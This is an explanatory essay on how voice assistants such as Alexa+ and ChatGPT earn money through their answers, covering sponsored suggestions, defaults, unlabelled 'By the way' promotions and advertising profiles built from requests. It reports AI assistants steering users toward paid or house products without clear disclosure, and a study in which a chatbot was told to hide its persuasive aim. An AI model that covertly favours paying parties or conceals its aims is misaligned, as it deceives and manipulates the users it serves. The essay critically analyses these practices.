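# Hidden Commercial Motives in Voice Assistants and How Users Judge Whom the Assistant Serves

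## What voice assistants are and what it means to know their purpose

A voice assistant is software that takes spoken requests and answers aloud, through a smart speaker, a phone, a television or a car. Apple released Siri in 2011 and Amazon released Alexa in 2014. Google has its own Assistant, and many AI chatbots now have a spoken mode. People use them to play music, check the weather, switch off the lights and order things. Amazon (2025) counts more than 600 million Alexa devices.

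The company that makes and runs an assistant, its provider, usually has other businesses. Seymour and Such (2023) point out in *Ignorance is Bliss?* that several major providers are world leaders in advertising and e-commerce, and see an obvious potential for conflict between profit and users' privacy. The same conflict can affect the assistant's answers. Someone who asks a speaker for batteries may hear a single suggestion, without learning how it was chosen, and has to guess whether it suits them best or pays the provider best.

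### From a spoken request to a spoken answer

Alexa makes a convenient example, because outside researchers have traced its workings in some detail. Put together, *Are you home alone?* (2020), a study of security flaws in Alexa's add-on apps, and *Smart Home Personal Assistants* (2019), a security review, give this sequence:

1. Software on the device detects the wake word ("Alexa") and starts sending sound to Amazon's cloud, meaning computers in the company's data centres.
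2. Amazon's software works out what the person wants.
3. Amazon's software picks something to handle the request. This may be one of Amazon's own built-in functions or a "skill", an app that another company has written for Alexa.
4. The handler produces an answer as text. A skill does this on a server outside Alexa's own system.
5. Amazon's software turns the text into speech, and the device plays it.

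The device itself processes only the wake word and sends all other commands to the cloud. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, by default the device streams audio only after it detects that word or someone presses a button, and Amazon then transcribes the request to help interpret it.

The third step matters most for what follows. *Smart Home Personal Assistants* notes that if a request matches no skill directly, the provider's software either tells the user so or picks a similar skill. The provider's employees write the rule for picking. The last step also matters, because an outside company's text is read in the same voice as Amazon's own, so a listener can easily mistake two companies for one.

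Older, command-based assistants matched each request to one of a fixed set of functions, and much of what they said was scripted. People at Amazon, for example, wrote Alexa's jokes and its replies to marriage proposals by hand. Newer assistants use language models, AI systems that generate new text or speech for each reply. Amazon announced its version, Alexa+, in February 2025 and now offers it to everyone in the United States and Canada. According to a technical post Amazon published at the launch, its software sends each request to whichever model suits it, and the models include Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude. Alexa+ can connect to several outside services to handle one request, such as booking a restaurant table and texting the plan to a friend. If a company doesn't offer such a connection, Alexa+ can use the company's website as a person would.

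Alexa+ also stores preferences, both those users state and those it infers from their behaviour. According to Amazon, it can draw on what customers have bought, listened to and watched, and on how they like to pay. Joining Alexa+ also turns on a follow-up mode, described in Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, that lets people keep talking without repeating the wake word.

Language models make it harder to work out whose interests lie behind an assistant's answer. A researcher could in principle collect and read all of a scripted assistant's replies, but a language model composes each reply under instructions that the user never sees. Amazon warns that such models often give different answers to the same question, so a recommendation may change from one day to the next for no meaningful reason.

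### What it does, how it does it, and for whom

What an assistant does, how it does it, and for whom are separate questions. Users mostly learn what it does by trying it, for example by asking for a timer and hearing it ring. The numbered steps above begin to explain how it works. They don't show whom it works for, because someone could memorize every step and still not know whether Amazon earns more from one brand of battery than from another.

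*Transparency of purpose* is how well users can tell what an assistant is for and whose interests shape its behaviour. *Perceived purpose* is what users believe about those interests, whether or not they are right. A user may mistake a paid suggestion for friendly advice, or suspect a sales pitch in an answer that makes nobody any money.

Regulation has tended to start with a simpler matter, which is whether people know that the system is an AI. Since August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with one. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether this knowledge makes people harder to persuade. They had 1,500 British adults converse with a chatbot that argued for a policy, and measured how far opinions moved on a 100-point scale. Opinions moved 12.6 points with no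 notice, 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label, and 6.3 when the notice also gave the chatbot's persuasive aim and its instructions. In every group at least 98% said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot, so the label gave them almost no new information.

The experiment involved one conversation about politics, so its numbers cannot be assumed to hold for a kitchen speaker recommending batteries. The fuller notice also combined the aim, the method and the chatbot's orders to hide the aim, so the experiment cannot show which of these caused the effect. It does show that people can know what they are talking to and still lack information about its purpose that would change their response.

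### Trust in a machine and trust in a company

Two accounts of trust, both older than any of these products, give the question of purpose a definite place.

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) examine why people rely on machines too much or too little. Their examples include a cruise ship whose crew let a faulty navigation system carry it off course for 24 hours, and paper mills whose operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. People base this trust on information about the automation's *performance* (what it does, and how reliably), *process* (how it operates, and whether its methods suit the task) and *purpose* (why its designers built it).

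The question of whom a voice assistant serves belongs under purpose, though Lee and See's definition of purpose only partly fits it. They define purpose partly by whether people are using the automation as its designers intended. That is usually good enough in a paper mill, where the designer and the operator both want paper, but a shopping assistant could work exactly as its designers intended and still work against the shopper. Their link between purpose and goodwill does apply to voice assistants, because purpose also covers whether the trusted party is well disposed towards the person relying on it and whether it has a motive to lie.

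Lee and See note that a machine has no intentions of its own, only those its designers built into it, but that people start to attribute motives to machines with human characteristics such as speech. They also report an experiment in which operators who had read a description of an automatic system's purpose trusted it on that basis from the start. The modern counterpart would be a product page, which a customer can read before asking the assistant anything. On its page for Alexa+, Amazon calls the product "she" and compares a conversation with it to talking with "an insightful friend".

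*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people who work together, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that it will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. Whether someone seems to deserve trust depends on *ability* (skill in the matter at hand), *benevolence* (wanting to do good to the truster, "aside from an egocentric profit motive") and *integrity* (keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable). Someone can be high in one and low in another. In the paper's example, an office mentor is skilled and honest but has no particular attachment to a junior employee. The employee perhaps should not confess a mistake to this mentor, who may use the confession in whatever way helps the company most.

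The worry about voice assistants is nearly the same, with the provider in the mentor's place. Lee and See match the terms of the two accounts as follows.

| Question about the assistant | Lee and See | Mayer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do, and how well? | Performance | Ability |
| How does it do it? | Process | Integrity |
| For whom does it do it? | Purpose | Benevolence |

The middle row is the loosest match, since integrity concerns principles and an algorithm only has steps. It still helps describe a provider that announces "we name paying brands first" and then does so. Such a provider keeps its word without putting the user first, so its integrity may be fine (if users find the rule acceptable) while its benevolence is doubtful.

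Benevolence may be too much to ask of any company. People buy batteries from shops without expecting the shops to care about them. Mayer and colleagues accept that people can cooperate without trust when the other side's motives happen to lead it to do what they want. A provider that recommends dud batteries will lose customers, so its interests mostly match the user's. This arrangement fails when those interests diverge slightly, such as when a slightly worse product earns the provider much more.

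A related objection is that the user has little to lose. Seymour and Van Kleek (2021), in *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants*, observe that home assistants leave people less vulnerable than industrial systems do, and that Amazon takes back anything bought through Alexa's voice interface. This lowers the stakes, but a refund only helps someone who notices that something is wrong. A buyer whose battery works well enough, and who never heard of the better one, has no reason to return it.

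Trust in the device can differ from trust in the provider. A person may doubt what Amazon does with the recordings from a speaker that never mishears, or be happy with Amazon as a shop but think its speaker useless. Lee and See cite a parallel in workplace research, where trust in a supervisor depends on that person's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while trust in the organisation depends on more remote factors, such as whether it seems just.

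Seymour and Such found signs of the same split among 1,314 British owners of voice assistants. They described hypothetical assistants, varied how much each one did online and how they explained it, and asked about trust, privacy and security. Trust in the companies seemed to be independent of how the device was explained. For some aspects of trust, the brand people already owned mattered more than anything the researchers told them about the new assistant. Respondents also often distinguished the provider's online functions from those of outside developers. So "I trust Alexa" could refer to the device, to Amazon or to whoever wrote the skill, and unless a questionnaire specifies which, its results will mix them. Leschanowsky, Rech and colleagues argue in their review of the field, *Evaluating privacy, security, and trust perceptions in conversational AI* (2024), that trust in these systems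 has to include the perceived intentions of the organisations that collect the data.

### Knowing that someone is trying to persuade you

In marketing research, Friestad and Wright (1994) argued in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* that earlier theories had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. In their model, customers actively draw on knowledge of the topic (batteries), of the persuader (Amazon sells batteries) and of persuasion itself (sellers like to mention their own brand first). A customer who recognises a remark as a tactic hears a sales pitch rather than a tip. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe persuasion knowledge as people's literacy in common marketing tactics together with their assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve. This knowledge doesn't always make people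 suspicious. The four studies in *Beyond Skepticism* showed that drawing on it can also make a seller more credible. But customers have to suspect persuasion before they can use this knowledge, and a brief spoken answer gives them few clues.

### A hidden commercial agenda

A hidden commercial agenda is a commercial aim that shapes what an assistant says or collects, and that nobody has told the user about in a way they would notice. The user may hear very little of it in what the assistant says.

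Suppose an assistant scores each product on its fit to the user, plus a weight times the revenue it brings the provider. Battery A has a fit of 8 and brings in no revenue. Battery B has a fit of 7 and brings in revenue of 3. The assistant recommends whichever scores higher.

| Weight on revenue | Score of A | Score of B | The user hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 | A |
| 0.2 | 8 | 7.6 | A |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 | B |

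At a weight of 0, the assistant serves the user alone. At 0.5, it recommends B, which fits the user one point less well but earns the provider more. The voice is just as pleasant and the answer just as prompt, so the user cannot tell the two assistants apart from the answer alone. Using B will not reveal the difference either, because it is a decent battery. Lee and See describe people inferring how a machine works from what it does, and then inferring what its designers intended. That reasoning fails here at the first step, because what the assistant does looks fine.

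In the middle row, revenue is already in the formula, but the user still hears the best answer because B overtakes A only when the weight on revenue passes one third. One good recommendation therefore does not prove that the assistant is disinterested. A poor one is also inconclusive, since the provider may have misjudged the fit. To find out, someone would need to see the formula, or ask many questions while knowing which products earn the provider money.

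With the weight fixed at 0.5, the provider can still vary what it tells people. The interest is concealed if the provider tells them nothing about it, or goes further and orders the assistant to keep quiet, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did when they instructed their chatbot not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

Or the provider might state in its terms of service that commercial relationships can influence recommendations. A lawyer or a journalist could find that statement and hold the company to it. Someone using the assistant at home almost certainly will not find it, because most users, as Seymour and Such put it, "blindly click through" privacy policies without reading them. By the definition above, an interest disclosed only in such a document still counts as hidden.

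The assistant might instead disclose this interest by saying, before it names B, that B's maker pays for the recommendation. The weight is still 0.5 and the user still hears B first, but the user now has a reason to ask about other options.

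## How companies earn money through what an assistant says

The battery example included the provider's revenue in a formula. Real providers don't disclose any such formula, but their public pages for advertisers show several ways an answer can earn money. The assistant may choose one product by default, include a paid product among its suggestions, add an unrequested suggestion, or favour its provider's own services. A device with a screen can also show an advertisement while the assistant talks. Amazon has done all of these with Alexa.

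### Why Alexa needs to earn more

Amazon sold its Echo speakers cheaply, in the hope that people would use them to shop. Mostly they didn't. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024, from internal documents, that Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. (That business also makes Kindle readers and Fire TV sticks, so the loss isn't all Alexa's.)

Amazon did much better with advertising. Its ad revenue grew from $2.95 billion in 2016 to $78 billion a year, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon's $78bn ad machine now sets the defaults agencies buy inside*. That total covers the whole company and doesn't show how much Alexa brings in. But it does mean that Amazon already had advertisers, billing and ad measurement when it looked for ways to earn money from Alexa.

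Language models made assistants more expensive to run, since every reply takes computing power. Amazon's capital spending in the second quarter of 2025 was $31.4 billion, up 90% on the year before, and much of the increase went on AI chips and data centres, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Alexa+ Ads Will Test Search*. On the earnings call that July, Mark Mahaney, an analyst at Evercore, asked how Alexa+ might make money and mentioned advertising as one possibility. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, answered that as people have longer conversations with the assistant, advertising could help them discover products and also be "a lever to drive revenue". Christoffel, in *Amazon already plans to put ads in Alexa+ conversations*, thought this was a poor way to win users for a new product. Jassy also raised the possibility of more subscription tiers, according to TechRadar's *If Amazon wants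 to kill Alexa+ stone dead*. Alexa+ costs $19.99 a month but is included with Prime, Amazon's paid membership scheme.

Jassy expected all this to happen "over time". The first advertisements in Alexa+ conversations appeared that November.

### One product, already in the cart

The oldest way to earn money through what an assistant says is to have it sell a product directly, without advertising. When a customer asked the original Alexa to buy a backpack, it offered one backpack, whereas an Amazon search on a computer shows a page of products. Alexa gave the price and a short reason for the choice, then put the backpack in the shopping cart. The customer only had to say "order it now" to buy it.

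Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Alexa, in you, I trust!*, tested how good those single choices were. They used a synthetic voice to make 1,000 shopping requests to an Echo Dot connected to Amazon's Indian site, and ran the same searches on a desktop computer at the same time, from the same account. The reason Alexa gave for its choice was that the product was "Amazon's Choice" for 662 requests and "a top result" for 251.

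Amazon describes "Amazon's Choice" products as highly rated, well priced and ready to ship. All 662 had an average rating of at least four stars out of five, which supports the claim about ratings. The phrase "a top result" was less reliable. The researchers asked 100 Amazon shoppers what they took it to mean, then checked the desktop results, and found that Alexa's product didn't fit the shoppers' reading in 81% of cases. Across all 1,000 requests, Amazon's desktop search ranked at least one product above Alexa's pick about 68% of the time. In a further survey on 30 requests where Alexa's pick differed from the top desktop result, people preferred the desktop result in about 73% of cases.

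None of this proves a commercial motive. The researchers used Amazon's desktop ranking as their measure of relevance, and Amazon has commercial interests there too. They also tested only the older Alexa, with one Prime account in one country. They found a mismatch between the reason people heard and the reason they thought they had heard, which could hide a commercial motive if Amazon had one. In one transcript, the "Amazon's Choice" for a hiking backpack was a 2,824-rupee model from AmazonBasics, Amazon's own brand. A listener cannot know whether Amazon picked that backpack for its ratings or for its profit margin.

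A default of this kind carries no advertising label, and perhaps nobody has paid for one. The provider can still profit from it.

### Paid products among the suggestions

Alexa+ usually offers several products, and sellers may have paid for some of them to appear. In May 2026 Amazon merged Alexa+ with Rufus, the shopping chatbot on its website and app, to create Alexa for Shopping, which is free to any US customer with an Amazon account. More than 300 million customers had used Rufus in 2025. Alexa for Shopping answers questions typed into Amazon's main search bar, and owners of an Echo Show, the Echo with a screen, can now browse the entire Amazon store by voice or touch. Amazon also uses conversations at home to suggest products in the app, and Alexa draws on purchases made there.

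The following month, *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (Amazon Ads, 2026) explained how advertisers could take part. On Echo devices, the format is called Alexa+ Conversational Ads, and it responds to what the customer is asking for. In Amazon's example, someone says "show me mirrorless cameras", and a sponsored camera appears among the results on the screen. The customer can ask Alexa+ about it or have it added to the cart. Swipe Insight's *Alexa Plus launches Sponsored Products in conversational shopping on Echo Show* describes the same thing from the seller's side, as a mix of sponsored suggestions and "organic" ones, which nobody paid for.

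Putting a paid camera in a list is placement. Amazon intends the format to do more than that, since it tells advertisers that it brings "brand messaging into personalized, natural dialogue". If the customer asks whether the sponsored camera is any good, Alexa+ has to answer, and what it mentions first could steer the customer toward buying the camera. Amazon doesn't explain to advertisers how Alexa+ handles that question.

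Nor does it explain the labelling. On its website, Amazon puts the word "Sponsored" beside a paid product, and a screen has room for the same word. But Amazon lists audio as one of the forms these ads can take, without giving the wording of an audio ad or saying how a listener would recognise it. That matters a good deal for a speaker without a screen. (Swipe Insight, writing about the earlier launch of sponsored products, found them only on the Echo Show in the United States.)

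Amazon automatically enrols any seller that already runs sponsored ads on its site, so a battery maker that paid to appear in search results may now also be advertised by the voice assistant in someone's kitchen, without having planned a voice campaign.

Some ads suggest a question for the shopper to ask. *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (Amazon Ads, 2026) describes short AI-written prompts that appear in search results and on product pages. Clicking one may open a conversation with the shopping assistant about the advertised product or brand. Amazon's software generates the prompts from the seller's product pages, brand shop and advertising campaign. Amazon tested them from November 2025 and began charging sellers per click on 25 March 2026.

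Amazon describes the prompts to advertisers as a "virtual product expert". A shopper could easily take that to mean an independent expert, when much of the expertise comes from the seller. Amazon reports that nearly 20% of shoppers who interact with a prompt go on talking about the brand, and that adding prompts to one type of ad raises conversions (mostly purchases) by 6%. The prompts appear on the website and app rather than in speech, but they show that advertisers can now buy the opening line of a conversation.

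Alexa for Shopping also has features that help the shopper, sometimes at the seller's expense. It shows up to a year of a product's past prices, which makes fake discounts easy to spot, and it can wait for a price to fall before buying. A user judging the assistant has to consider both roles, since it might save them $40 on a laptop and then suggest a laptop bag whose maker paid for the placement.

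Amazon keeps adding places where it can earn money from what its assistant says. On 6 November 2026, it began letting some customers shop with the assistant by text message. Rijo (2026) points out in *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now* that Amazon did not say whether ads will appear in the replies. A text message, like a spoken answer, has room for only a few products.

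### Suggestions nobody asked for

Alexa owners have complained for years about suggestions that begin with "By the way". Alexa adds them after answering requests unrelated to shopping, such as checking the weather or setting a timer. They are often for a feature or skill the user hasn't tried. Alexa delivers the suggestion in the same voice as the answer, with no label.

Many of these suggestions are tips about features rather than conventional ads. A speaker has no menu, so its owner may never discover a feature unless someone mentions it. Amazon still benefits when people use Alexa more, and it benefits more directly when the suggestion is a subscription. Alexa could respond to a request for a song outside the customer's plan by offering a trial of Amazon's paid music service. Alexa uses "By the way" to introduce both useful tips and sales offers, so users can't tell them apart by the phrase.

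Google ran into trouble with the same phrase, "by the way", in March 2017. Owners of its Google Home speaker could ask about their day and hear the time, the weather and the traffic. On the day Disney's live-action *Beauty and the Beast* opened in cinemas, some also heard, "by the way", that the film was out. The speaker then described a change to the plot, commented on it as if it had an opinion, and suggested asking about Belle, the heroine.

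People posted recordings of the message about the film online and called it an advertisement, which Google denied. Google first said, punning on the film, that the Assistant invites "partners" to share their tales. It later said that it hadn't intended the message as an ad, that the feature sometimes mentioned timely content, and that the company could have done better. The message disappeared from the speakers.

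Google may have been telling the truth, in that Disney hadn't paid for the message, but this probably made little difference to listeners. They had asked about their own day and heard a promotion for a studio's film on its opening day, in the same voice that had just told them about the traffic. Whether Disney paid matters for judging Google's motive, but listeners had no way to find out, and they reasonably drew their own conclusions from what they heard.

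### The provider's own services

A provider can also profit without an outside advertiser by sending people to its own products. The simplest way is to make its own service the default. Someone who asks Alexa for a song without naming a service generally gets it from Amazon Music, unless they have chosen another service in the settings. The song plays without a disclosure label, and most people wouldn't expect one.

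Amazon openly promotes Alexa+ as a way for Prime members to get more out of Amazon Photos, Prime Video and Amazon Music. This may help people who already pay for Prime, and it also makes them more likely to renew.

Apple is a milder case. Christoffel contrasts Alexa+ with Siri, which had less AI but no ads, and hopes that Siri will never promote Apple's films. That worry came from a notification about its *F1* film that Apple had recently sent iPhone owners through Wallet, the app that holds their bank cards. The notification annoyed people even though no outside advertiser had to pay for it.

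### Advertisements on the screen while the assistant talks

Amazon's first advertisements in Alexa+ conversations were of this kind. They are called Conversational Entertainment Ads and run on the Echo Show in the United States. When someone asks Alexa+ what to watch, the screen includes a sponsored film, series or channel. The customer can then subscribe to the channel, or buy or rent the title, by touch or voice.

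Amazon widened the supply of these ads in steps:

- In November 2025 it launched them for packages that promote subscriptions, which also ran on Fire TV, its television system.
- On 7 April 2026, as Amazon Ads' *Prime Video Sponsored Tiles ads now available on Alexa+* (2026) explains, it extended them to companies that buy "Sponsored Tiles" on Prime Video through Amazon's own staff. Every new order in the existing package would include Alexa automatically.
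- On 17 June 2026 it opened them to advertisers who place their own orders, according to Amazon Ads' *Self Service Sponsored Tiles ads now available on Alexa+* (2026).

Amazon classes the format as display advertising, so the paid part is a picture and the spoken answer need not mention it. Amazon also tells advertisers that the format "seamlessly integrates" sponsored content into voice queries, which suits advertisers but makes the ads harder for users to spot. Neither announcement describes a label or a spoken notice. Amazon can earn money both from the advertiser and from its share of whatever the customer then rents or subscribes to.

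On 23 June 2026, Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) introduced Alexa+ Agentic Ads, which also appear on the Echo Show but don't require the user to ask a shopping question first. A person who often plays Jill Scott's songs may see an ad for one of her concerts, then ask Alexa+ about it, check which seats are available and buy tickets by voice. The tickets arrive in their Ticketmaster account. In another example, a customer who wants ideas for dinner sees an ad for the pizza chain Papa Johns and starts an order. Alexa+ remembers their favourite topping and asks whether they'd like a large pepperoni.

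The ad is easy to recognise because it shows a picture of a pizza with a company's name on it. The exchange that follows is harder to classify. Alexa+ asks about pepperoni in its usual voice, using something the customer told it in an earlier conversation. At that point, it is both taking the customer's order and making the advertiser's sale.

### What "over 40% more" means

All these routes matter more if people tend to accept whatever the assistant suggests first. One figure from Amazon seems relevant. In August 2026, as it was making Alexa+ free on compatible Fire TV devices in the United States, the company reported that customers were picking Alexa's top recommendation "over 40% more" than with the original Alexa.

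Amazon's 40% figure is the increase in how often customers pick the top result with Alexa+ compared with the old Alexa, not the share of people who take the first suggestion. Amazon didn't give the starting rate, so that share could be low or high. Rijo (2026) notes in *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+* that Amazon also didn't give the period, describe the customers it counted or explain its method.

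| Share picking the top recommendation with the old Alexa | Share after a 40% rise | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 2 percentage points |
| 20% | 28% | 8 percentage points |
| 50% | 70% | 20 percentage points |

In the first case, 93% of people still don't take the top recommendation. In the last, most people do, so the first position would be worth a lot to an advertiser. From the 40% rise alone, we can infer only that the old share was at most about 71%, since a higher share would have risen past 100%.

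Amazon's wording is also ambiguous, because "picking more" could mean that a larger share of searches end with the top recommendation or that the total number of such picks has grown. Rijo takes the figure to refer to the share, which is the natural reading. Amazon reported at the same time that people have nearly twice as many conversations with Alexa+ on Fire TV. If, for example, 100 searches used to produce 20 such picks and 200 searches now produce 28, the number of picks has risen by 40%, while the share has fallen from 20% to 14%.

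Even with a proper baseline, the cause would be unclear. Amazon may well be right to credit smarter recommendations, since Alexa+ can handle follow-up requests such as "something newer" or "with a female lead". But people might also pick the first title because they see fewer alternatives. Amazon also doesn't say whether a sponsored title can count as the top recommendation. The figure is decent evidence that people's choices changed in some way, but a poor measure of how much they rely on Alexa's first suggestion.

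### Advertising in ChatGPT, and whether it reaches the voice mode

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October, the ad business covered 89 countries and had attracted more than 100,000 advertisers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Adams (2026), in *Amazon pilots ad services in ChatGPT*, reports a US trial in which Amazon sells ad space in ChatGPT to its advertisers, while OpenAI decides where the ads go.

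Unlike Amazon, OpenAI puts ads below the assistant's answer. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the ads are labelled and appear on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, but not on Plus or more expensive plans. For example, someone planning a shared meal sees ChatGPT's tips first and an ad for a grocer's enchilada kit underneath. OpenAI chooses ads mainly by the subject of the conversation, but may also use past chats if the user has left personalisation on. It states that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, that advertisers cannot alter or rank answers, and that the model cannot see the ads unless the user shares one with it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in a post quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI to Test Ads in ChatGPT Free and Go Tiers* that the company "will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you".

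In the battery example, OpenAI's promise means that revenue has no weight in the answer and counts only in the box underneath. Users cannot check this themselves, but the promise is definite enough that a researcher or a former employee could show it to be false. Amazon makes no comparable promise to advertisers about Alexa+, and could hardly do so while selling them a place among the recommendations.

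OpenAI's published rules don't make clear whether people who talk to ChatGPT aloud get ads. *Ads in ChatGPT the basics* lists only visual parts of an ad: the advertiser's name, a logo, a title, some text, a web page and an image. OpenAI has announced no spoken format, but it hasn't exempted voice mode from ads either. ChatGPT keeps a written record of spoken conversations, so an ad might appear beneath it on the screen, where someone listening through headphones without looking at the screen wouldn't see it. It seems that ChatGPT doesn't speak ads at present, and that OpenAI hasn't promised it never will.

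That missing promise matters because OpenAI has already changed its early limits. At launch, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*, OpenAI did not show ads to logged-out users or after ChatGPT had generated an image, and it excluded advertisers in health and financial services. By October it was showing ads to some logged-out users, accepting some advertisers from those two industries, and testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. Its account of how it ranks ads also changed. In February, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) described putting the most relevant advertiser first, while the later rules also factor in advertisers' bids. OpenAI has not changed its central promise about answers or its rule against ads near conversations about health or politics.

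OpenAI's *Ad policies* allow the company to remove ads that imitate ChatGPT's appearance, functionality or voice closely enough to mislead people. ("Voice" here may mean a style of writing as much as a sound.) An advertiser whose message imitated the way ChatGPT speaks would risk breaking this rule, whereas Amazon sells something close to that as a feature. But OpenAI is also moving towards conversational ads. In September it began testing "business-sponsored agents" with some US advertisers, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个*. If people end up chatting with a company's agent inside ChatGPT, the line beneath the answer will do less to separate advertising from ChatGPT's own answers.

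### Google, Apple, Meta and Anthropic

The other large providers have mostly kept advertisers out of their assistants' spoken answers, for different reasons and with different degrees of commitment.

Google makes most of its money from advertising, and by 2025 it was placing ads in the AI-written answers of its search engine. When the trade magazine Adweek reported in December 2025 that ads were also coming to the app for Google's Gemini assistant, Dan Taylor, a Google vice president for advertising, replied that the app had no ads and that Google had no current plans to change that. Taylor was describing only the present, so his statement commits Google to less than Altman's promise commits OpenAI.

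Apple makes most of its money from devices, which gives it less reason to sell space in Siri. But even without ads in Siri, Apple has a large commercial stake in which service handles users' searches. Evidence in the US government's antitrust case against Google showed that Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022, mainly to be the default search engine in Apple's browser.

Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, so it can earn money from an answer that contains no ad. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told investors in April 2025 that he saw a large opportunity for product recommendations and ads in Meta AI itself, once more people were using it. Investors were the first to hear of this plan, as they were with Jassy's remarks three months later.

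Anthropic is the clearest case of a provider that promises no advertising. When OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) called ads in chats "a key sticking point" among AI companies, and Anthropic had just bought Super Bowl commercials to announce that its assistant Claude would stay ad-free. *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private* summarises Anthropic's argument that advertising suits many settings but not conversations in which people reason through problems or discuss sensitive matters. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and from businesses, so it gives up less revenue by refusing ads than Google would. The promise covers only Anthropic's own assistant, and Alexa+, which runs partly on Claude models, has ads.

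### The case for advertising

Providers defend advertising on two main grounds, and both have something to them.

Advertising pays for access. ChatGPT is expensive to run, and many people, in Sam Altman's words, "want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay". OpenAI argues that ads let it offer them more than it otherwise could. A labelled ad under an answer may be a very good bargain for someone who cannot afford a subscription. People on the Free plan can also switch ads off if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. This gives them a real choice and shows them roughly what the ads pay for.

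So far, ads have covered only a small part of the cost of free access to ChatGPT. Ad revenue of $1 billion a year, divided among the more than one billion people who were using ChatGPT each week in August 2026, comes to about a dollar per person per year. This average is only a rough guide, since many of those people see no ads and the business is young. Advertising mattered mainly because OpenAI expected it to grow, and a company with that expectation will feel some pressure to show more ads, or more effective ones.

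The argument fits Alexa+ less well. It applies to free access on Fire TV, but Prime members already pay for a membership that includes Alexa+, and Amazon Ads doesn't mention exempting them from ads. Anyone who would rather pay more to avoid ads would need the kind of extra tier that Jassy left open as a possibility.

The second argument for ads is that they help people discover things. People often ask an assistant for help because they don't know what is available, and an ad can tell them about something they would have missed. Amazon argues that conversation makes ads more useful, because a customer who asks for the best lamp for a child's room has explained exactly what they need. OpenAI argues much the same and adds that ads help businesses of all sizes find customers. The claim about businesses of all sizes sounded unconvincing in February, when advertisers in the pilot had to commit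 at least $200,000, according to Adweek. It is more convincing now that companies can place their own orders and more than 100,000 have advertised.

Discovery doesn't explain why the advertiser should have to pay. If a lamp is the best one for the room, a good assistant should suggest it without payment. Payment makes a difference only when it moves a product higher than its merits would, or when the assistant doesn't know enough to rank the products properly. The second case is a respectable defence of paid suggestions, because a new company with a good lamp and no reviews may have no other way to get noticed. Users worry about the first case, but the suggestion they get is the same in both.

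OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the ads had not affected its measures of users' trust and that few people dismissed them. It didn't publish the measures, and a low dismissal rate could mean that people like the ads or that they have stopped looking at them. TechRadar's writer thought that labels would create a problem for sellers. If Alexa recommends three products and then a fourth marked as sponsored, shoppers have little reason to buy the fourth. If Alexa warns that some suggestions are sponsored without saying which, they have little reason to trust any of them. The first concern is too pessimistic, since people buy sponsored products from search pages every day, and a sponsored product can still be a good one. The second is harder to answer, and it is most serious for speakers that have no screen to show a label.

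## How voice requests feed advertising profiles

A provider can also earn money from a request after the assistant has answered it. Someone who asks a speaker for dog-training tips may get honest, unsponsored ones, and advertisers may then pay more to reach that person on an unrelated website. The user can't detect this from the answer, which is the same either way.

An advertising profile is a set of labels, such as "pet supplies" or "homeowner", that a company attaches to a person so that advertisers can choose whom to reach. According to Amazon's *Interest-Based Ads*, the company sorts customers into "audiences" by their shopping and entertainment interests.

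### What a request leaves behind

A spoken request can leave a recording, a transcript and interaction data, meaning a record of what happened as a result.

A voice recording contains more information than a transcript or interaction data. Besides the words, it can give clues to the speaker's age, health or mood, and it may include other people in the room. *From Speech to Data* (2024), a study of Google's speakers, mentions an Amazon patent for inferring people's physical and emotional states from their voices in order to target ads, though a patent doesn't show that the company uses the method. A transcript loses the tone of voice, but the words alone can be sensitive, such as a question about a rash or an overdue loan. Interaction data may show only that an account opened a particular skill at 11 p.m., but even this is revealing if the skill is for people trying to stop drinking.

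Privacy settings mainly cover recordings and transcripts. Amazon lets Alexa users delete both, but may keep records of what Alexa did for them and which products they searched for. Mozilla Foundation's *Amazon Echo Dot* gives the example of someone who buys a pregnancy test through Alexa and then deletes the recording. Amazon still has the record of the purchase and may use it to choose ads. Users can also tell Amazon not to save recordings, but Amazon then keeps the transcripts for 30 days after the last exchange in a conversation.

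Some of this record-keeping is unavoidable, since Amazon can't deliver a parcel or ring an alarm without a record of the request. But Amazon can also use the same record for advertising, and the customer doesn't see that use.

### An audit with nine invented customers

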